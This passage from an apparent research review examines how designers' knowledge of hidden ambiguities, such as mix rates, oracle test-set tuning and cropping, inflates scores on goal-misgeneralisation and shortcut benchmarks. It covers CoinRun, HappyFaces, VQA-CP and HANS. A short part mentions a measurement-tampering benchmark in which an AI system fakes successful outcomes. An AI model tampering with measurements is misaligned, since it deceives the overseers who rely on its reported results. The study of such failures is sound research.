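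| Network | Accuracy with the first unlabelled set | Accuracy with the second unlabelled set |
|---|---|---|
| Plain multilayer network | 89.2% | 55.4% |
| ResNet18 | 56.7% | 77.0% |

Each network succeeded with the set of unlabelled data in which the rule it was biased towards always conflicted with the true one, which is the case that suits D-BAT. With the other set, it did little better than guessing. Choosing the unlabelled data could therefore make either network outperform the other.

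The architecture's large influence has a theoretical explanation. Benoit and colleagues prove that a large set of hypotheses can satisfy the diversity requirement without containing a useful one. For $n$ test examples with two possible labels, there are $2n-1$ hypotheses such that no two agree on more than half the examples and none is right on more than half. Disagreement alone is therefore not enough to find the intended goal. A method also needs a preference for sensible rules, which in practice comes from the architecture, the pretraining and the designer's choices.

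Learning more hypotheses, so that one of them might be right whatever the benchmark, did not substitute for this knowledge in the experiments of Benoit and colleagues. With their second-best models on Waterbirds, D-BAT's worst-group accuracy (its accuracy on the hardest of the four combinations of bird and background) was 57.1% whether it learned two, three, four or five hypotheses. DivDis's accuracy varied between 48.4% and 51.7% without a clear trend, and got worse with as many as 64 hypotheses.

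Lee and colleagues seem to say the opposite, since they call it crucial to use the correct number of hypotheses. But their evidence comes from a benchmark with four competing features, where each image is made of four tiled pictures and any one of them is enough to predict the label. Going from two hypotheses to four raised accuracy from 66.5% to 75.1% for the picture of a house number and from 62.5% to 66.1% for the picture of clothing. The two results are compatible, because extra hypotheses help when there are extra concepts to find but do not compensate for the wrong network or the wrong mix rate. In both cases, the designer does best when they know how many concepts the benchmark contains.

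The number of hypotheses matters even more in ACE. $F$ hypotheses can disagree in $2^F-2$ patterns, which means two patterns for two hypotheses, six for three and 14 for four. Each pattern has its own lower bound. By default ACE divides the overall bound equally among the patterns, but the concepts may not conflict in each way equally often.

### The assumed bound in ACE

An explicit setting for the mix rate is better than an assumption hidden in a formula, because readers can see it and vary it. Daniels and colleagues varied it in an experiment on the original Waterbirds data, in which bird and background match in about 95% of the training images, by running ACE with assumed lower bounds of 0.1 and 0.5.

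| Method | Worst-group accuracy for birds | Average accuracy for birds | Average accuracy for backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 51.1% ± 10.2 | 84.7% | 63.1% |
| ACE, bound 0.1 | 53.9% ± 12.8 | 88.9% | 74.0% |
| ACE, bound 0.5 | 70.9% ± 2.3 | 92.8% | 90.7% |
| DivDis | 67.7% ± 8.1 | 91.0% | 72.9% |
| D-BAT | 33.1% ± 23.4 | 60.2% | 68.7% |

Raising ACE's lower bound on the mix rate increased its worst-group accuracy by 17 points. With the smaller bound, ACE was barely distinguishable from ordinary training on this measure, given the spread between runs. With the larger bound, it scored higher than DivDis. The mix rate in these data is about 0.5, so both bounds are valid and the proof covers both. Zero is always a valid bound too, but with it ACE does nothing with the unlabelled data. The benefit comes from a bound close to the true rate, so the designer needs some idea of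 that rate to set the bound.

Daniels and colleagues propose to estimate the mix rate from unlabelled data. ACE's loss on held-out examples should stay roughly level as the assumed bound rises, and increase once the bound exceeds the true rate. A designer could train with many bounds and pick the highest one before the increase. The signal was very strong on artificial images and moderately strong on more realistic ones. If this works in general, it removes a major way for inside knowledge to enter a method. But somebody has to decide how large an increase counts, and Daniels and colleagues say they chose their threshold ad hoc, using oracle information about the mix rate and test performance. They leave to future work whether the same threshold suits other datasets.

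They also adapted the loss to the dataset. For three artificial datasets with balanced classes, they set a separate bound for each pattern of disagreement. For three more realistic ones, they pooled the patterns. In one of these, a set of celebrity photographs, 49% of the unlabelled examples showed one kind of conflict and only 1% the other. The choice between the two versions significantly affected accuracy, and to choose well, a designer needs some idea of how common each kind of conflict is.

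In the measurement-tampering tests, the researchers trained on only one of the two patterns, because in that benchmark the AI system never tampers when the outcome is actually good. That fact follows from the task description, and an engineer working on a real system might know it too. The researchers set the bound to 0.1 in a benchmark where about 10% of the untrusted examples were faked successes, but 0.1 was also their standard low setting, so the match may be a coincidence.

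When scoring the classifiers, Daniels and colleagues used labelled test data to decide which hypothesis stood for which concept. With two hypotheses, this choice takes one bit of information, as did the human choice in the CoinRun experiment. Some such choice is unavoidable. DivDis also needs one, and by default its designers used 16 labelled examples from the test distribution to pick one of two hypotheses.

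Using labelled test data to set $\alpha$ or to decide when to stop training is different, because these choices affect which hypotheses the method learns. Pagliardini and colleagues tried several values for $\alpha$ and kept the one with the best accuracy on labelled validation data. The chosen values ranged from 1 down to 0.000001, depending on the experiment. For Waterbirds, the validation data came from the same distribution as the test data.

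The results for D-BAT on Waterbirds suggest how much this can matter. Pagliardini and colleagues reported an average accuracy of 88.7%, while Daniels and colleagues got 60.2% with the same type of network. Ordinary training scored almost the same in both papers (86.0% and 84.7%), so the data can't explain the gap. The value of $\alpha$ may explain part of it. Pagliardini and colleagues chose 0.0001, while Daniels and colleagues, who tuned without labelled test data, used 0.15. The two teams also trained for very different lengths of time, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of $\alpha$.

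There is some disagreement about whether designers need labelled test data to choose a method's settings. Lee and colleagues found on Waterbirds that settings with high accuracy on held-out training data also tended to do well on the hardest test images. Daniels and colleagues expect this to fail when the competing concepts match perfectly in training, because a classifier that uses only the background would then score perfectly on held-out training data. Their results support this, since the training-side loss was uncorrelated with DivDis's test performance. For ACE they instead used the total loss on labelled and unlabelled validation data, which tracked test accuracy almost perfectly and had the advantage of requiring no test labels.

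### HappyFaces, a benchmark scored by mix rate

In 2022 Aligned AI released HappyFaces, a benchmark that makes the mix rate part of the score. Its images show smiling or non-smiling faces with the word "HAPPY" or "SAD" written on them. In the labelled images the word always matches the expression. The unlabelled images include all four combinations, and a method has to produce two classifiers, one for the word and one for the expression. The announcement, *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization*, sets two measures of success:

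- the lowest mix rate at which both classifiers are more than 90% accurate;
- the average performance over mix rates from 0% to 30%, scaled so that perfect performance scores 1.

Low mix rates are harder because the method has fewer conflicting images to learn from. They are also closer to the announcement's eventual aim of noticing an ambiguity from a single image. The best results at the time were 92.5% accuracy at a mix rate of 10%, and 0.903 for the average. Mostly random behaviour can reach 75% accuracy. For example, two identical classifiers that both read the word perfectly would be right about every word and half of the expressions.

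Asking for both classifiers is a good design because it leaves no single intended goal for a method to favour. On Waterbirds, DivDis and the better version of ACE were less than two points apart on birds but nearly 18 points apart on backgrounds, so a score for birds alone would have hidden most of the difference in how well they separated the two concepts.

A method can also be tuned to the benchmark's scoring range. Aligned AI compared DivDis with two versions of its own method, one of which it had tuned for low mix rates. DivDis works best at a mix rate of around 50%, as the announcement acknowledges, which is outside the scored range. The range is public, so tuning for it broke no rule, but a method tuned for low rates may do worse at high ones. In the 2025 experiments, ACE with a bound of 0.1 was the best method at a mix rate of 0.1, and its accuracy dropped as the rate rose. Someone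 with new data and an unknown mix rate wouldn't know which version to use.

The rules forbid giving the algorithm any information, "implicit or explicit", about which combination an unlabelled image belongs to. They don't restrict what its designer knows, and the designer has read that there are two features with two values each. A commenter on the announcement used this knowledge to sketch a simple solution, which sorts the unlabelled images into four clusters, uses the labels to identify the two clusters that also occur in training, and assigns the other two in both possible ways to get two classifiers. The number four comes from the benchmark's description. Aligned AI held back a test set, which protects against memorising images, but its composition is similar to that of the public validation set, so the designer can still know the ambiguity in advance.

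When another commenter wanted to use HappyFaces for a hackathon with a single mix rate, someone replied suggesting two challenges, one at 50% and one at 10%. That would be simpler to run, but every entrant would know the exact mix rate, which ACE's designers have to guess or estimate.

### Seven entry points

Knowledge of a hidden ambiguity can enter a method in at least seven places, and readers can ask the designers a question about each.

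- **Number of hypotheses.** Two hypotheses suit a benchmark with two named goals. Does the method still find the intended goal when the number of hypotheses doesn't match the number of goals?
- **Mix rate.** The rate may be an explicit setting, as in ACE, or follow from the penalty, as in DivDis and D-BAT. How does the score change when the designers don't know the mix rate of the unlabelled data?
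- **Choice of unlabelled data.** Balancing X-rays by chest drain requires knowing about the drains. Could somebody who had never heard of the proxy goal have collected the same data?
- **Input features.** Cropping a HappyFaces image separates the word from the face before any learning begins. What did the designers remove, add or emphasise in the input, and would they have done the same for an unfamiliar task?
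- **Architecture.** This includes pretraining, which affects which concepts a network can easily tell apart. How many networks did the designers try on the benchmark, and what did the others score?
- **Exploration policy.** An agent in a game collects its own unlabelled data, so the way it explores affects how often it sees the goals conflict, as with the CoinRun agent that moved mainly right. Did the designers fix the exploration policy before they knew what would change in the test levels?
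- **Oracle selection.** Labelled test data can guide the choice of settings, stopping points and hypotheses. Which of these choices would the designers have had to make differently without the labels?

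## How much can such knowledge raise a score?

Nobody seems to have told one team about a benchmark's hidden ambiguity, kept it from another team, and compared their scores. But researchers who build classifiers met the same problem earlier, and some of their experiments are similar. They use the word "shortcut" for a feature that predicts the right label in training but not in the test. A proxy goal is the equivalent for rewards. In their experiments, knowing the shortcut raised accuracy by anywhere from less than one point to about 40 points. Most of the models date from 2019 to 2022, so the effects may differ in current systems.

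### A test with the answers turned round

In visual question answering, a model receives a picture and a question about it, and picks one answer from a list of more than a thousand. Models often guess from the question alone. For example, most questions that begin "Is there a" have the answer "yes", so a model can do well on them without using the picture.

Aishwarya Agrawal and colleagues built the VQA-CP benchmark in 2018 to catch this habit. They sorted the questions in an existing dataset, VQA v2, into 65 types by their first few words. They then grouped questions that shared both a type and an answer, and randomly assigned each whole group to training or test. *Don't Take the Easy Way Out* (Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer, 2019) gives the example of questions starting with "What sport". Their most common answer is "tennis" in the training set and "skiing" in the test set, so a model that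 gives the usual training answer will fail on these questions.

As a side effect of this construction, answers that are common for a question type in training tend to be rare for that type in the test, and vice versa. *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (Teney, Kafle and colleagues, 2020) showed that the two sets of frequencies are roughly the inverse of each other, and found three troubling practices among researchers who used the benchmark.

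- Most of the published methods relied on the way the benchmark was split, some by design and some inadvertently. One even used the question-type labels that had determined the split.
- Nearly all researchers used the test set to choose settings, because the benchmark has no official validation set. This is oracle selection.
- To check that a method still worked on ordinary data, researchers retrained it on VQA v2. The answers there are much more balanced, so a method that reverses the training frequencies has little to reverse and does little damage.

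Teney and colleagues then built a control that had the knowledge but no remedy. It counts how often each answer $a$ occurs with each question type $t$ in training, and draws its answers at random with probability

$$P(a\mid t)\ \propto\ \frac{1}{\text{count}(a,t)}.$$

The control uses only the first few words of the question, not the picture. If 90 of 100 training answers for a question type are "yes" and 10 are "no", it answers "no" nine times out of ten. It leaves out answers that are very rare in training.

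Another of their controls uses an ordinary trained model but replaces its top-ranked answer with the second-ranked one. For a yes/no question, this usually means giving the opposite answer. They scored each system on the test set and on 8,000 questions held out from the training set.

| System | Yes/no: test | Yes/no: held-out training data | Number: test | Number: held-out training data | Other: test | Other: held-out training data |
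|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 42.98% | 79.45% | 12.18% | 49.59% | 43.95% | 55.66% |
| Random answers, training frequencies | 25.87% | 70.10% | 9.27% | 32.79% | 2.57% | 10.55% |
| Random answers, inverted frequencies | 83.25% | 55.36% | 49.30% | 11.12% | 0.02% | 0.00% |
| Ordinary model, top answer ruled out | 82.44% | 44.12% | 27.63% | 25.00% | 22.26% | 20.85% |

The best published methods in the comparison reached 72.78% on yes/no questions and 31.12% on number questions. Random answers beat both scores, and so did the model that gave its second choice on yes/no questions. Both controls did far worse on held-out training data, which shows that neither had learned to answer questions.

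The inverted guesses fail on the remaining questions because there are too many possible answers, which keeps their overall score down to 31.81%. But a designer could easily get round this. Teney and colleagues note that a simple classifier can tell which kind of answer a question needs more than 99% of the time. Their overall scores imply that about 29% of the test questions are yes/no questions, 15% ask for a number and 56% are of other kinds. A system that used inverted guesses for the first two kinds and the ordinary model for the rest would therefore score about

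$$0.29\times 83.25+0.15\times 49.30+0.56\times 43.95\approx 56\%.$$

The ordinary model scored 38.82% overall, and the best published remedy scored 52.01%. Knowing how the benchmark was split raised the score by about 17 points without any remedy, more than any published remedy in the comparison did.

The best published method was Learned-Mixin+H, by Clark and colleagues. About 11.5 points of its 13-point lead over this ordinary model came from yes/no and number questions. The method may have exploited the inversion, but a model that made better use of the pictures would also improve on those questions, so a high score on VQA-CP is consistent with either explanation.

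### What was left of the gains

Teney and colleagues recommend judging methods by the "other" questions, which are much harder to answer by a trick. When trained on these questions alone, three published methods gained 1.4, 3.2 and 4.7 points on the test set. Two of them also improved on held-out training data, and the third lost less than a point. These look like real improvements, though members of Teney's team designed all three methods. The method with the largest gain also does best on VQA-CP when given the question types.

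Another control tested the designers' explanation of why two methods, HINT and SCR, work. Both train a model to base its answers on the parts of a picture that people consider relevant. *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA* (Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, 2020) found that accuracy on VQA-CP rose from 40.1% to 48.2% with HINT and 49.1% with SCR. The researchers then used the same methods to train models on irrelevant or random parts of the picture. HINT scored 48.0% to 48.1%, and SCR 49.1% to 49.2%. A simple penalty that pushed the scores of all answers towards zero, applied to only 1% of the training data, gave 48.9%. The gain came from weakening the model's memory of the usual training answers, and the human guidance added nothing measurable.

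Such guidance may still be useful, though the scores on VQA-CP were no evidence of that. *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA* (2024) argues that earlier evaluations hid the benefits of guidance, because many training and test questions lacked the visual information a model would have needed.

Si, Meng and colleagues tested whether gains on VQA-CP carried over to other shortcuts (*Language Prior Is Not the Only Shortcut*, 2022). They built nine test sets, each for a different kind of shortcut, such as a keyword in the question or an object in the picture. For each set, they found groups of questions in which some answers were much more common than others, then tested models on the questions with rare answers.

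| Model | VQA-CP | Mean of the nine tests |
|---|---|---|
| UpDn, an ordinary model | 41.57% | 46.80% |
| UpDn with Learned-Mixin+H | 52.01% | 45.85% |
| UpDn with SSL, which balances the training data | 57.59% | 45.62% |
| LXMERT, pre-trained on many pictures and texts | 47.19% | 53.70% |

Both remedies made the ordinary model slightly worse on average. Even on the new test for question types, the closest to VQA-CP, Learned-Mixin+H gained only 0.93 points instead of 10.44. One reason is that Si and colleagues kept the natural answer frequencies in the training data, so a method suited to inverted frequencies had less of an advantage. LXMERT, which has no special defence against shortcuts, beat the ordinary model on all nine tests.

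### Knowing the shortcut, or only that there is one

VQA-CP is an extreme case because its split made one simple trick very effective. Research on language offers a better comparison between designers who know the shortcut and designers who don't.

In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second. In MNLI, a standard training set, the answer is usually yes if the sentences share most of their words. The HANS test set includes many pairs for which this rule fails. In an example from *Mind the Trade-off* (2020), "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not imply "The doctor paid the actor".

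Clark and colleagues used their knowledge of this shortcut directly. They first trained a small model on hand-picked features, such as the share of words in the second sentence that also occur in the first. They then trained the main model together with it, combining the two sets of probabilities as

$$\hat p=\mathrm{softmax}(\log p+\log b),$$

where $b$ comes from the small model and $p$ from the main one. Only the main model changes during this training. When the shortcut already gives the right answer, the main model gains little by learning the shortcut too. At test time it works alone. A simpler version, called reweighting, reduces the weight of training examples that the small model gets right. With the language model BERT, reweighting raised accuracy on HANS from 62.40% to 69.19% and lowered it on MNLI by less than a point.

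Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*, replaced the small model with one that needs no description of the shortcut. They trained a copy of the main model on a small sample of the data for several passes. Such a model learns simple surface patterns first, so an example it gets right with great confidence probably contains a shortcut. They compared the two approaches on HANS, where BERT scored 61.5% without any remedy.

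| Training method | Gain with hand-picked features | Gain without them |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | 7.7 points | 7.1 points |
| Combined probabilities | 6.4 points | 7.0 points |
| Lower confidence on suspect examples | 7.6 points | 6.2 points |

Knowing the shortcut raised the score by half a point on average. Even that gain may be noise, since Clark and colleagues saw large differences between runs of BERT on HANS. *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020), which also presents a method that doesn't require knowing the shortcut, reports standard deviations of 10 and 20 points over six runs on one part of the test. On a fact-checking task, Utama and colleagues found that hand-picked features gave an advantage of 0.1 to 0.9 points.

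This is good evidence that a designer doesn't always need to know the shortcut. *Learning to Model and Ignore Dataset Bias with Mixed Capacity Ensembles* (2020) had used the best result with a known shortcut as an upper bound for HANS, and methods without that knowledge came very close to it. Utama and colleagues still assumed that shortcuts are simple and that models learn them quickly, which is true of word overlap but may not be true of other shortcuts.

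Clark and colleagues also ran an experiment that comes close to measuring the value of a single fact about a test. In Adversarial SQuAD, a model has to find the answer to a question in a passage to which the test's makers have added a misleading sentence that resembles the question. Because of this resemblance, the researchers built a small model that ranks sentences higher if they contain many of the question's words. They then built a second version that ignores pronouns and numbers, because the misleading sentences never contain any from the question.

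On the main version of the test, the score without a remedy was 42.54. Learned-Mixin+H raised it to 48.30 with the first small model and to 51.84 with the second. Knowing one detail about how the test was made therefore added 3.5 points to a gain of 5.8. The researchers acknowledge that they tuned Learned-Mixin+H on the test set, but the method of combined probabilities, which has no setting to tune, showed a similar difference (44.41 with the first model and 47.17 with the second).

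Their approach transferred in the sense that it improved results on all five datasets they tried. But for each dataset, they had to build a new small model using what they knew about that dataset's shortcut.

### More than one shortcut

Knowledge of one shortcut can also make a method worse at resisting another. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* with UrbanCars, a set of artificial pictures in which the task is to tell city cars from country cars. The background and a second object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow, each match the type of car in 95% of the training pictures. The researchers measured how far accuracy fell when one or both cues were misleading. The table shows the results for ordinary training and for DI, a method that uses labels for the shortcuts.

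| Shortcut labels in training | Misleading background | Misleading object | Both misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | −15.3 points | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| Background only | +2.2 | −27.0 | −25.2 |
| Object only | −36.1 | +2.8 | −35.8 |
| Both | −2.2 | −1.0 | +0.4 |

DI with background labels made the classifier more than twice as dependent on the other object, but it would have looked like a complete solution if UrbanCars had varied only the background. The other three methods that use labels showed the same pattern, though the effect was small in one of them.

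Some methods try to identify the shortcut automatically from what a network learns first. The results of one such method, EIIL, depended on how long the first network trained. With one pass through the data, accuracy fell by 4.2 points when backgrounds were misleading and by 24.7 when objects were. With two passes, it fell by 21.5 and 6.8 points respectively. The results differed because networks learned to use the background first and the object a little later. A designer who knew only about backgrounds would have chosen one pass, which would have scored better on a benchmark that tested only backgrounds.

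Knowing about both shortcuts did help. Li and colleagues' method, Last Layer Ensemble, uses altered training pictures for each known type of shortcut but needs no labels. It lost 2.1 points for backgrounds, 2.7 for objects and 5.9 for both together. This is a real success, but the method covers only the shortcuts its designers listed.

The same team discovered an unplanned shortcut. In ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, many pictures of cartons have a watermark in Chinese characters. When the researchers put a similar watermark on every test picture, the accuracy of a standard network, ResNet-50, fell from 76.1% to 49.4%. This comes close to a test with a held-out ambiguity, since the designers of earlier methods presumably didn't know about the watermark.

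Li and colleagues compared methods by retraining only the last layer of the network. Ordinary training lost 25.4 points when the watermark appeared, and eleven methods that did not target watermarks lost between 23.4 and 33.5 points. Adding watermarks to random training pictures reduced the loss to 5.8 points, almost 18 points less than the best of those eleven methods.

That figure may be too high for other kinds of training. When researchers trained the whole network, a general-purpose method called CutMix reduced the loss from 26.7 to 14.8 points, and some large pre-trained models lost only three to five points. Better training can therefore recover some of the lost points even when nobody knows the shortcut. But none of the models avoided the shortcut entirely, and *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (2024), a survey of the same problem in language models, still lists dealing with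 multiple shortcuts, especially unknown ones, as a task for future research.

Even knowing every shortcut does not always raise a score. *An Investigation of Critical Issues in Bias Mitigation Techniques* (Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, 2021) retested seven methods with the same networks and tuning procedure. On photographs of celebrities with one main shortcut (gender as a clue to hair colour), three of the five methods that use shortcut labels beat ordinary training by 7 to 8 points. On Biased MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with seven shortcuts, all five did worse than ordinary training, even when all seven shortcuts were labelled. This is perhaps because seven shortcuts with ten values each define ten million groups of pictures. A method that used no shortcut labels did best there, with 56.6% against 42.0% for ordinary training.

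### Settings chosen with test data

A designer can also pass on knowledge of a test without understanding the shortcut, by keeping whichever settings score best. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) measured this effect with DomainBed, a collection of tests in which a classifier trains on data from several sources and is then tested on data from a new one. The paper compared nine algorithms on seven datasets, trying 20 random combinations of settings for each algorithm and test source. Repeating the whole study three times brought the total to 45,900 trained networks.

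When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose settings using held-out training data, no algorithm beat the average score of ordinary training (67.0%) by more than a point. Oracle selection raised average scores by only about two points. These results don't show that all earlier gains came from oracle selection, because they also used a larger network, stronger data augmentation and careful tuning, which raised the score of ordinary training above previously published results. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz say their results do not refute earlier work, because other algorithms might benefit from the same improvements.

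The effect was much larger on Colored MNIST, the dataset most like a goal misgeneralisation benchmark. Its designers coloured handwritten digits so that colour predicts the label during training but misleads during testing. The invariant risk minimisation (IRM) algorithm looks for features that work equally well across all training sources.

| Data used to choose settings | Ordinary training | IRM | Difference |
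|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out training data | 52.0% | 51.8% | −0.2 points |
| Test data (oracle selection) | 58.5% | 70.2% | +11.7 points |

Oracle selection raised IRM's score by 18.4 points on Colored MNIST, compared with an average of about half a point on the other six datasets. The researchers limited it to 20 looks at the test data for each test source and did not use that data to choose when to stop training. A designer who works on a benchmark for months will usually look at the test data far more often.

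Si and colleagues found a smaller effect of the same kind. On their nine tests, SSL beat its base model by 0.24 points when they used test data to choose among trained models, but trailed it by 1.18 points when they used ordinary validation data.

Choosing settings with training data may be unfair to good methods. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) raises the same worry as Daniels and colleagues, that held-out training data favour models that rely on the misleading cue. This may well have happened to IRM on Colored MNIST. The 70.2% shows that some settings work much better than ordinary training. But a user without labelled test data would not know which ones, so Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz regard an algorithm as incomplete until its designers say how to choose its settings.

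### From classifiers to agents

Giving the opposite answer would work for some agents. In the second maze, where agents nearly always chose the yellow star over the red gem, a designer could add a rule sending the agent to the object it would otherwise avoid. That would roughly reverse the result, although the agent would have learned nothing about gems. CoinRun is harder to game this way, because ruling out the right end as the goal doesn't determine where the agent should go instead. The same is true of the "other" questions in VQA-CP, on which inverted guesses were almost always wrong. Still, a script that ran to the wall and then turned back might collect a fair number of coins, and its score would show how much of a remedy's success a simple trick could explain.

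Testing on held-out training data exposed the tricks in VQA-CP, and testing an agent on the original levels, where the coin is at the right end, could expose similar tricks. If a remedy has taught the agent to pursue coins, it should still get them there. But passing this check proves little, because an agent that only heads for the right end would pass too.

The encouraging results from language research are harder to apply. MNLI contains some sentence pairs for which word overlap gives the wrong answer, and the methods of Clark and Utama give these pairs more weight. Clark and colleagues note that reweighting needs at least a few examples without the shortcut. The standard CoinRun training levels have none, so the information that distinguishes the goal from the shortcut has to come from somewhere else. The half-point advantage on HANS is therefore a poor guide to how much knowledge helps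 when the training data are completely ambiguous.

ACE beat the standard agent in CoinRun by 12.57 points. Knowledge of the split raised scores on VQA-CP by about 17 points, and oracle selection raised IRM's score on Colored MNIST by 18. The tasks are too different to compare directly, and these figures don't show that ACE's lead came from such knowledge, but the lead is too small to rule that out.

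## Which remedies need to know the ambiguity, and is that wrong?

Objecting to a remedy because it uses what its designers know about the ambiguity may seem to demand the impossible. If the training data fit two goals equally well, any method that reliably finds the right one must use other information. Langosco and colleagues note that practitioners may need to supply more information when many patterns explain the training data. Using what you know is also part of safety engineering. Engineers designing a bridge, for example, are expected to find out about the local wind.

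### Is cropping the picture cheating?

This argument came up in the comments on the HappyFaces announcement, *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization*. One commenter asked how to stop entrants from cropping the images so that one classifier sees only the face and the other only the word. The reply was to ask people not to cheat this way, because it would be "using their own implicit knowledge of what the features are".

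A commenter, Koen, agreed that this would be bad form in a benchmark of general capabilities, but said that someone buying an alignment product from a startup would prefer one with a lot of knowledge about the problem built in. Aligned AI answered that companies should employ engineers who know the product. It had meant the benchmark as a toy model of a tool that works on top of what those engineers have built, and helps them when features that used to occur together unexpectedly stop doing so. Koen accepted this.

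A method meant to handle unforeseen ambiguities can't rely on knowing them in advance. Engineers who already know that the word and the face will conflict should crop the word out of the images, and then they don't need such a method. Whether cropping is cheating depends on what is claimed about the result. It is true that a classifier trained on cropped images recognises smiles even when the caption is wrong, but it would be false to claim, from the same score, that the method separates features nobody has pointed out to it.

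### Assumptions for one ambiguity and for many

An assumption such as "the face is in the upper part of the image" helps with HappyFaces and almost nothing else. The assumption that the competing features conflict in at least a tenth of the unlabelled data could hold for many datasets, and a designer can commit to it before seeing any of them. If it is false for the next dataset, the method will fail there for a reason everyone can see. The objection is correct that every method needs assumptions, but that doesn't justify fitting them to one benchmark. A useful check is whether the designer could have written the assumption down before learning which benchmark came next, and then used it there unchanged.

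Designers may also use their knowledge of what they want. A laboratory that wants its agent to collect coins knows this whatever the levels look like, and it would know the goal of any other task it set. It would not normally know that reaching the right end of the level is the rival goal, or that the coin is about to move. A remedy that needs only the intended goal can therefore still be called general. In practice the two kinds of knowledge are hard to separate, because someone who describes the intended goal after reading about CoinRun will probably stress that the coin matters wherever it is.

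The table sorts the main remedies by what designers have to supply.

| Remedy | What the designers supply | Must they name the unwanted behaviour first? |
|---|---|---|
| Separating training levels | Levels where the goals conflict, with correct rewards | Usually, to know what to vary |
| Minimax expected regret | A range of levels that includes such conflicts, with correct rewards | No |
| Asking for help | A way to detect unfamiliar situations, and an expert | No |
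| Inoculation prompting | A description of the unwanted behaviour | Yes, at least in general terms |
| Concept ablation | The unwanted concept's location inside the model | Yes |
| Alignment midtraining | Documents that describe the intended goal | No |

In the main experiments on these remedies, the researchers knew which unwanted behaviour to look for, even when the remedy didn't require it. In a few experiments they held back part of that knowledge, and those deserve the most attention.

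### A few levels that separate the goals

The simplest remedy is to include some training levels in which pursuing the proxy goal earns less reward. Langosco and colleagues trained CoinRun agents with different percentages of levels in which the coin was randomly placed. They counted how often agents reached the end without the coin, and separately how often they died or got stuck. The second count matters because a clumsier agent would also reach the end less often. With the coin randomly placed in just 2% of training levels, agents ran past it much less often, and raising that percentage helped further.

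The two per cent threshold does not apply to every environment. In the first maze, the same researchers placed the cheese at random within a region around its usual corner and gradually enlarged the region. Agents improved as it grew, but they kept using the location as a guide until the region was quite large, presumably because an agent that heads for the corner loses little time when the cheese is near it. In the grid worlds of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, ordinary training needed about 10% of levels to be separating levels in two environments and about 1% in the third.

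The original CoinRun levels already varied in layout and obstacles, but that variety alone did not help. Somebody had to suspect that the coin's position mattered in order to vary it, and Langosco's team knew because they had discovered the failure. A designer without such a suspicion could vary everything the level generator controls. That would cover many ambiguities, but it would miss any feature the generator cannot vary, such as an unnoticed watermark.

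### Minimax expected regret

Abdel Sadek and colleagues automate the search for separating levels. Their method uses regret, the gap between the best attainable reward on a level and what the agent gets. For a policy $\pi$, a level $\theta$ and the true reward $R$,

$$G^{R}(\pi;\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V^{R}(\pi';\theta)-V^{R}(\pi;\theta),$$

where $V^R$ is the total reward the policy can expect, with later rewards counting for less. An adversary, which is another part of the training program, selects levels on which the agent's regret is high, and the agent trains on those. If the agent goes to the corner and ignores the cheese, its regret is high on levels with the cheese elsewhere, so it gets more of them. The aim is a policy whose worst-case regret is as low as possible, hence "minimax".

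The paper proves one theorem about ordinary training and one about this method. The first assumes that rewards run from 0 to 1 and that a share $\alpha$ of the training levels separate the goals. A policy that pursues the proxy perfectly loses nothing on the other levels and at most 1 on each separating level, so its average reward is at most $\alpha$ below the best possible. Real training only gets within some margin $\varepsilon$ of the best, so if $\alpha\le\varepsilon$, it can produce the proxy-seeking policy. For example, if 1% of the training levels separate the goals, this policy loses at most 0.01 on average in training, but it may lose nearly all the available reward once most levels separate them.

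For the second theorem, suppose the policy can see which level it is in. One policy could then act optimally on every level, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy whose worst-case regret is within $\varepsilon$ of this minimum has regret of at most $\varepsilon$ on every level, and therefore on any mixture of levels it meets later. This argument doesn't depend on the proxy goal, so the guarantee covers every proxy.

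Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared ordinary training with two adversarial methods. One stores and replays high-regret levels it finds, and the other also edits them to make new ones. The share of separating levels ranged from 0.001% to 10%, with further runs at 0% and 100%. When the cheese was usually in the corner, every adversarial method generalised correctly with 1% separating levels, while ordinary training needed 10%. The strongest combination, which edited levels and calculated regret exactly, worked in all three environments at every share above zero.

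That exact calculation used a program that solves each maze, and most real tasks have no such program. When the researchers instead estimated the best attainable reward from the agent's highest score on that level, the editing method did worse on keys and chests than ordinary training. The agent was unlikely to score highly on the separating levels by chance, so the estimates were too poor to guide the adversary correctly.

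The researchers say they assume no knowledge of the proxy goal. This is true of the adversary, but the method still depends on the designer getting two things right.

- **Separating levels must be within reach.** When the training levels contained none, the replay method had nothing to find. Editing could still prevent misgeneralisation, but only if the permitted edits could create separating levels, for example by moving the cheese. Whoever writes the list of edits decides this.
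- **The reward must be correct on those levels.** The program behind a maze pays for cheese wherever it lies. In the second maze, where one object matches the training goal in colour and the other in shape, somebody has to decide which of them earns the reward before an agent can train on such a level, and by then they have noticed the ambiguity.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge both conditions. They also adapted all three environments from known failures and wrote separate generators for levels that distinguish the goals and levels that don't. The results show that the adversary can find rare conflicts, but not how often an ordinary generator would include the conflicts that matter. Still, the method wouldn't need to change for a blind trial, which makes it one of the better candidates.

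### Asking for help

Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that other assumptions may be necessary if no separating level is available before the agent is deployed. They point to agents that notice when a situation is unfamiliar and ask an expert what to do, with a penalty for asking. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* tried this in CoinRun. The designers don't have to foresee the rival goal, because the expert provides the missing information when the agent needs it.

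They do need a rule for what counts as unfamiliar. A CoinRun level with the coin in the middle looks much like any other level. If the agent's internal state does not represent the coin, as that paper's findings suggest, a detector that relies on the internal state gets little signal when the coin moves. A detector that compares whole images might pick up the change, but it might also trigger a request for help whenever the background is new. A designer who knows that the coin will move can choose a detector that picks it up, so designers should report how many detectors they tried. CoinRun's ambiguity was already public in 2024, so success there is weak evidence about ambiguities nobody has described.

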